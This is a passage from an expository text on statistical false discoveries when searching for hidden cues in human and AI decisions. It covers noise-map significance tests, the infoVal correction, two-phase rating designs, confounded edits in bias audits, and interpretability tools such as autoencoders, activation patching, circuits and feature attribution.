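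A Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of flagging any false pixel below 5%. With 784 pixels, it raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 4.0, and the tester needs about three times as many trials to detect the same weight as without the correction. With the 150,528 values of a full-size colour picture, the threshold is 5.1 and the multiple is 4.5. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false pixels among those flagged, which is often enough when a cue covers many pixels.

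Bonferroni is too strict for a smoothed map, because neighbouring pixels rise and fall together and so don't give independent chances of an error. Chauvin and colleagues introduced tests for such maps in 2005. These tests use the expected number of chance peaks, which for a peak above *t* standard errors is roughly

(*A*/*w*²) · (4 ln 2)/(2π)^(3/2) · *t* e^(−*t*²/2),

where *A* is the area searched and *w* is the width of the smoothing filter at half its height.

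*Reverse correlating trustworthy faces in young and older adults* reports an experiment that applied the pixel test to an area of 4,275 pixels, with a filter about 7 pixels wide. The formula gives a threshold of about 3.9 standard errors, compared with 4.4 for Bonferroni. Even with the lower threshold, no pixel in any participant's map was significant. The researchers then combined the maps within each age group and found significant areas. To check that people in a group agreed, they correlated each person's map with the group's map inside those areas. The correlations averaged 0.33 and 0.22 for the two groups. This check is weak if the group map includes the person's own data, because a map tends to correlate with any average that includes it, even when every answer is random.

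Chauvin's team also developed a cluster test, which looks for groups of neighbouring pixels above a lower threshold. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019) note in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* that the analyst has to choose the filter and the threshold, and that the choice between the two tests depends on whether the cue is likely to be small or widespread. Cluster tests can report false clusters far too often if their assumptions are wrong. In brain imaging, common software packages found false clusters in up to 60% of analyses, when the rate should have been 5%.

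A *permutation test* makes fewer assumptions and requires no new queries. The tester shuffles the recorded answers so that they no longer match the noise patterns that produced them, makes a map from the shuffled data and records its highest peak. After repeating this a few thousand times, the tester accepts a peak in the real map only if it is higher than 95% of the recorded peaks. If the experiment had two signals, the tester shuffles the answers to each signal separately.

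The tester can also find a spot with half of the trials and test it with the other half. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call selecting and testing on the same data "double dipping" and warn that the results are usually invalid. In a map of 784 pixels that the system does not use, the most extreme pixel is typically 3.3 standard errors from zero. It would look significant at the 0.1% level if the tester treated it as the only candidate, but its expected value in new data is zero.

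The maps from the two halves can also be used to estimate how well the full map matches the template. If the two maps correlate at *c*, the squared correlation between the full map and the template is about 2*c*/(1 + *c*). For a noiseless linear observer with 784 pixels and 5,250 trials, the halves should correlate at about 0.68. The formula then gives 0.81, which is the square of the 0.9 correlation that the trial formula predicts. *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces* describes a similar check that compared each person's maps from two sessions.

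Neither correction nor replication removes a systematic error. For example, the blur from smooth noise appears in both halves of the data, and more trials only make the affected pixels more significant. A peak in a blurred map is therefore evidence about a region rather than a single pixel.

### Does the map contain any signal?

A reverse correlation experiment always produces a picture, even if every answer was random. Brinkman and colleagues designed a measure called *infoVal* to detect this. It treats the map as a list of pixel values *p_i* and calculates its length:

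*x* = √(Σ *p_i*²).

When someone chooses noise patterns consistently, the same pixels keep adding up and the map is longer. When the choices are random, they mostly cancel. The researchers simulate 10,000 people who answer at random to the same stimuli, then compare the real map with the simulated ones:

infoVal = (*x* − median of simulated lengths) / (1.4826 · *MAD*).

*MAD* is the median distance of the simulated lengths from their median. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, multiplying MAD by 1.4826 gives their standard deviation. Brinkman and colleagues treat a score above 1.96 as evidence of signal. In their simulations of 1,000 trials, random answers exceeded this threshold 4.8% of the time.

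However, their code did not match their formula. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that the code added up the absolute pixel values instead of taking the square root of the summed squares, and left out the constant 1.4826. They repeated the simulation both ways. The table shows how often the score exceeded 1.96.

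| Share of answers that were random | Original code | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| 87.5% | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| 75% | 55.3% | 30.2% |
| 62.5% | 97.0% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

The correct formula produces fewer false alarms than intended but misses more real signals. Ron Dotsch, who maintains the standard software, accepted the correction. The current manual, *Reverse-Correlation Image-Classification Toolbox* (Dotsch, 2026), still describes 1.96 as a 5% cut-off, although the rate in the corrected simulation is far lower. An analyst who wants a 5% rate could set the cut-off at the length that 5% of the simulated maps exceed, which would recover some of the lost power.

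Testing whether a map's squared length exceeds chance takes far fewer trials than producing a readable map. For a noiseless linear observer and white noise, the squared length should pass the 5% threshold after about 100 trials with 784 pixels, and after about 1,400 with 150,528. The trials needed for this test grow with the square root of the number of pixels, while those needed for a map of a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of pixels. But the test shows only that noise somewhere in the picture influenced the answers, not that a particular feature of the map, such as a bright corner, is real.

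### Seeing patterns in noise

People sometimes see things that are not there, and reverse correlation can use this. In the experiment that recovered an S from pure noise, observers firmly believed they saw the letter in some of the pictures (Gosselin and Schyns, 2003, *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*). In a second experiment, observers saw a smile on a face.

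The first experiment used pictures of 50 by 50 pixels. A noise picture of that size typically has a correlation of only about 0.02, positive or negative, with any particular S. If an observer said "yes" to the 10% of pictures that best matched their idea of an S, the average correlation between those pictures and that S would be only 0.035. The S in the final map therefore came from the observer's choices.

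Claiming that the stimuli contained an S would be a false discovery, but claiming that the observers responded to S-like patterns would not. The same is true of the digits that Borji and Lin found in their noise maps. However, the experimenter had already named the S in the question. A tester looking for a hidden cue learns more from a part of the map they did not ask about, such as a spot in the corner of a map for "dog".

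People can also see patterns in the finished map that are only noise. The average of 1,000 random patterns varies only about 3% as much as a single pattern, so software increases its contrast before displaying it. *Visualising mental representations* (2017) explains that adjusting each map separately makes as much signal as possible visible but also amplifies the noise. A map made from random answers can then look as vivid as one with real structure. If all the maps share one scale, a map with little signal stays faint. Dotsch's manual warns that the default setting for single images adjusts each one separately, so maps with different noise ranges can't be compared by eye.

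### Asking other people to judge the maps

Social psychologists often ask new people to judge the maps. In a typical *two-phase* experiment, one group of participants repeatedly chooses which of two noisy faces looks more like, say, a police officer, and a second group does the same for another category. The researchers average the chosen faces into one face per category, then ask a third group to rate how trustworthy or threatening the two faces look.

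Cone and colleagues (2020) showed in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* that this design produces too many false positives. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations* explains that the test of the ratings doesn't account for the random variation that went into making the faces. Two faces made from random choices will differ by chance. If the raters agree about that difference, the test will count their agreement as evidence of how people picture the two categories.

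A short calculation shows how large the problem can be. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the difference that individual raters report between the two faces, and *τ* the standard deviation of the chance difference between the faces themselves. With *n* raters, the true false-positive rate of a test at the 5% level is the probability that a standard normal value lies further from zero than

1.96 / √(1 + *nτ*²/*σ*²).

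If *τ* is 0.3*σ*, the false-positive rate is 24% with 20 raters, 54% with 100 and 77% with 500. The rate rises because more raters measure a meaningless difference more precisely.

*Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt, 2024) cites an estimate by Cone and colleagues that about 66% of past research might have inflated error rates, which does not mean that 66% of the findings are false. In *The Mind's "Aye"?*, Axt, Siemers and colleagues converted 148 analyses from earlier experiments into ordinary survey questions and reached the same conclusion in 55% of them. The other 45% are not all false positives, because people may hide their views in a survey or be unaware of them. But 84.7% of the original results were significant, which suggests that researchers may have published few of their null results.

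The remedy is to have people rate each participant's map separately and include the variation between participants in the analysis. *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations* does this, analysing 527 individual images and using the averaged ones only as illustrations. Individual maps are noisier than averaged ones, so Schmitz and colleagues let participants choose from 12 or 20 noisy faces at a time instead of two, to get a clearer map from fewer trials.

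A tester can make the same mistake by showing two averaged noise maps from a network to a hundred people, or to a vision-language model a hundred times, and counting each judgement as separate evidence. This mistake is easy to avoid with a network. The tester can make 50 maps from 50 separate batches of noise, have each one judged without revealing which network or label it came from, and count each map, rather than each judgement, as one piece of evidence.

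### When an edit changes more than the cue

Testing named cues usually involves far fewer comparisons than a noise map, so chance findings are easier to control. The study of hiring, loans and admissions by Arcuschin and colleagues corrects for every cue that enters testing, even if the pipeline later drops it. This limits chance findings to an average of at most 0.05 per run. Across seven models and three tasks, chance should account for only about one of the 52 reported effects.

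Repeated looks at the data can undo this control. If a tester checks the results at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as they reach the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. The pipeline instead requires a result at stage *s* to reach the level

2(1 − Φ(*z*/√*t_s*)),

where *t_s* is the share of the applications used so far and *z* is the ordinary threshold for the corrected level. The rule is slightly too generous, because the final look uses the full corrected level even though earlier looks have already spent some of it. For fifty cues and looks after 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 2,500 applications, the error rate rises by only about 2% of its intended value.

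Confounded edits, which change something besides the cue, are more dangerous. A paired test checks whether the edit has an effect, but the tester wants to know whether the *cue* has one. The test can therefore correctly reject the null hypothesis and still lead to a false discovery. Arcuschin and colleagues' checking model removed 42% of the proposed cues for this reason.

The filter is imperfect because a cue passes even if the checking model rejects a quarter of its sampled pairs. If a quarter of all pairs contained an unintended change that raised acceptance by 15 points, the average effect would be 3.75 points, slightly more than the average effect the study reported. Testing more pairs would only make this false effect more statistically significant. In one published pair, the edit gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, an unlikely combination that could make the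 application look artificial.

Making the same change in several ways helps distinguish its effect from the side effects of a particular edit. In the hiring test, some edits changed "Neil" to "Neila", others changed the pronouns, and others added a phrase such as "male Director". Each kind of edit has different side effects. "Neila", for example, is a much rarer name than "Neil". All 11 reported gender effects in hiring favoured women, which would be surprising if different side effects had caused them.

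A tester can also use a *placebo edit*, a similar change to the text that adds an irrelevant fact. If adding a sentence about religion changes a loan decision, the tester can instead add a sentence of the same length about the applicant's favourite season. If both sentences have a similar effect, that would suggest the model is responding to the presence of an unexpected personal detail.

### Why planted biases don't measure false discoveries

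In the planted-bias test of the pipeline, all 80 cases had a real bias because the researchers had told the model to use the cue. The test therefore measured how often the pipeline finds a real bias, but could not measure how often it reports a cue that the model ignores.

The pipeline never called the bias hidden in the 40 cases where the model openly stated it, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of this kind of false report is below about 7%. But the cue affected the model's decisions in every case, so this result doesn't measure how often the pipeline reports a cue that has no effect.

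To measure that error rate, a tester needs cues that the model has no reason to use, such as whether an application's reference number is odd or even. If the pipeline tested 100 such cues and reported none, the rate would probably be below 3%. This would take about 250,000 runs, at about 1,250 pairs per cue and two runs per pair. Changing one digit of a reference number is unlikely to change anything else by accident, so the tester should also use realistic edits that might, such as rewriting a paragraph to mention an irrelevant hobby.

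Randomly swapping the "with" and "without" labels within each pair takes much less computation because it reuses existing answers. It checks the statistical test and the stopping rule, but it can't reveal a confounded edit, since swapping the labels removes the confound's effect along with the cue's.

### False findings inside a model

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe a brain scan of a dead fish that seemed to show activity. A typical scan measures about 130,000 small volumes of the brain, so without correcting for the number of tests, at least one false positive is almost certain. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, who refer to the salmon in the title of their critique of AI interpretability, argue that researchers should test explanations of a network against a suitable null hypothesis, for example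 by comparing them with what the same tool finds in a random network.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of language models with random weights. Another language model then described the features and tested how well each description predicted when the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models.

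This is possible because the text itself has structure. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on the word "loan". The description of that feature may be accurate even though the network has never learned anything about loans. Features of trained networks may still be meaningful, and Heap and colleagues suggest also measuring how abstract the features are. But a clear description is not evidence that a decision depends on the feature. In *Pando*, too, autoencoders hardly helped the investigator name the fields that a model used.

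Changing activations can give researchers stronger evidence, but it can also mislead them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens. Suppose a network has two perpendicular directions in its activations, *u* and *w*, each of length 1. The position along *u* is +1 for one name on a résumé and −1 for another, but later layers ignore it. The position along *w* affects the decision, but it is zero for every ordinary résumé. The network therefore does not use the name.

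A researcher now tests the direction *v* = (*u* + *w*)/√2. The test takes the activations for the second name and replaces their position along *v* with that of the first name. The two sets of activations differ by 2*u*, so the change is

(2*u* · *v*)*v* = √2*v* = *u* + *w*.

This moves the activations by 1 along *w*, to a position they would never normally reach, and the decision may change. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that *v* carries the name to the decision. Testing *u* and *w* separately would prevent this mistake, because neither replacement would change the decision. Later layers ignore the position along *u*, and both names have the same position along *w*.

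Makelov and colleagues found examples of the problem in real language models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions. The arithmetic above is not in dispute, but it is still unclear how often the error occurs in careful work. The error is most likely when researchers search for whichever direction has the largest effect. Karvonen and Marks instead used the average difference between two groups of activations, which cannot include a direction like *w* because its value is the same in both groups.

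Another difficulty for researchers who look for circuits is that more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check the possible explanations systematically, and found many circuits and interpretations that fitted equally well. For example, a network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two cues is present could check that at least one cue is present, but not both. Or it could check for each cue without the other, and give the same answer on every input.

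The researchers note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control the network. The lack of one is also less of a problem for finding hidden cues, because the two procedures give different accounts of the steps inside the network but both correctly identify the cues it uses. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour only on a narrow set of inputs is riskier, since it may include a cue that only accompanies the real one.

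*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns some of these concerns into formal tests of whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, whether the rest of the model is irrelevant and whether every part of the circuit is necessary. Circuits that researchers had built into models by hand did well on the tests, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. The tests can reject a poor explanation, but they don't measure the share of published circuits that are wrong.

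### When attribution is no better than guessing

An attribution method scores each part of the input, and a tester may take a high score as a sign that the system relies on that part. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that for some questions this inference can be no more reliable than guessing.

Their result applies to methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as a blank picture or an average over many inputs. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Two popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, have both properties.

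A model with a single input *x* shows the difficulty. Suppose the baseline is *x* = 0, the tester is interested in *x* = 3, and three models have these outputs:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Output at 4 | Score for *x* at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | +2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

Completeness requires a score of +2 in every case. Yet raising *x* from 3 to 4 increases A's output, leaves B's unchanged and lowers C's. A tester who used the score to predict these changes in output would report an effect in B that doesn't exist.

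The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. The *sensitivity* of a test is the share of real effects it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of absent effects it correctly rules out. For guessing, the two add up to 1. A tester who knows only the attribution and that the model belongs to a sufficiently varied class, such as moderately large neural networks, can't guarantee a higher total.

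This worst-case result concerns changes to the input near its current value, and it does not show that SHAP fails on most trained networks. It also doesn't cover a plain gradient, which is not complete but does describe the effect of a very small change. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once the tester has a specific question, running the model on changed inputs can work better than a more complex attribution method. In the example, running the models at *x* = 4 answers the question directly. For the same reason, explaining the saliency maps of Pong agents required an experiment with a hidden or frozen opponent.

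### What has been measured

Existing benchmarks such as *Pando* could fill some of the gaps. Each rule in *Pando* leaves at least six of the ten fields unused, so its data could show how often each tool leads an investigator to name an unused field. The published field score combines these errors with missed fields. Before counting a named field as an error, researchers would also need to edit that field to check that training had not taught the model to use it as an extra cue.

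The table shows what a tester can currently say about each approach.

| Approach | Null hypothesis | Usual source of false discoveries | Available control | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in a noise map | Noise at the pixel is unrelated to the answers | Testing many pixels; blur | Correction, permutation, new trials | 5% per map by design; not measured for hidden cues in networks |
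| Length of a whole map (infoVal) | All answers are random | Reading a significant score as proof of a particular cue | Separate test of the suspected region | 0.6% in simulations with a cut-off of 1.96 |
| Ratings of averaged maps | The groups' maps differ only by chance | Ignoring variation between the people or batches behind each map | Rating individual maps | No single rate; about 66% of past research may be affected |
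| Edits to a named cue | The edit does not shift decisions either way | Edits that change something else | Checked edits, several versions, placebo edits | Not measured on unused cues |
| Autoencoder features | A random network gives equally clear features | Structure in the text itself | Random networks; editing the cue | Not measured |
| Changes along a direction in the activations | The direction does not carry the cue to the output | Activating a direction that ordinary inputs leave unchanged | Testing the parts of the direction separately | Not measured |
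| Circuits | The circuit explains the behaviour no better than a random one | Several circuits fit; too few kinds of input | Formal tests; new inputs | Not measured |
| Complete and linear attribution | Changing this part of the input has no effect | The same score fits models that behave differently | Running the model on changed inputs | No general rate; no better than guessing in the worst case |
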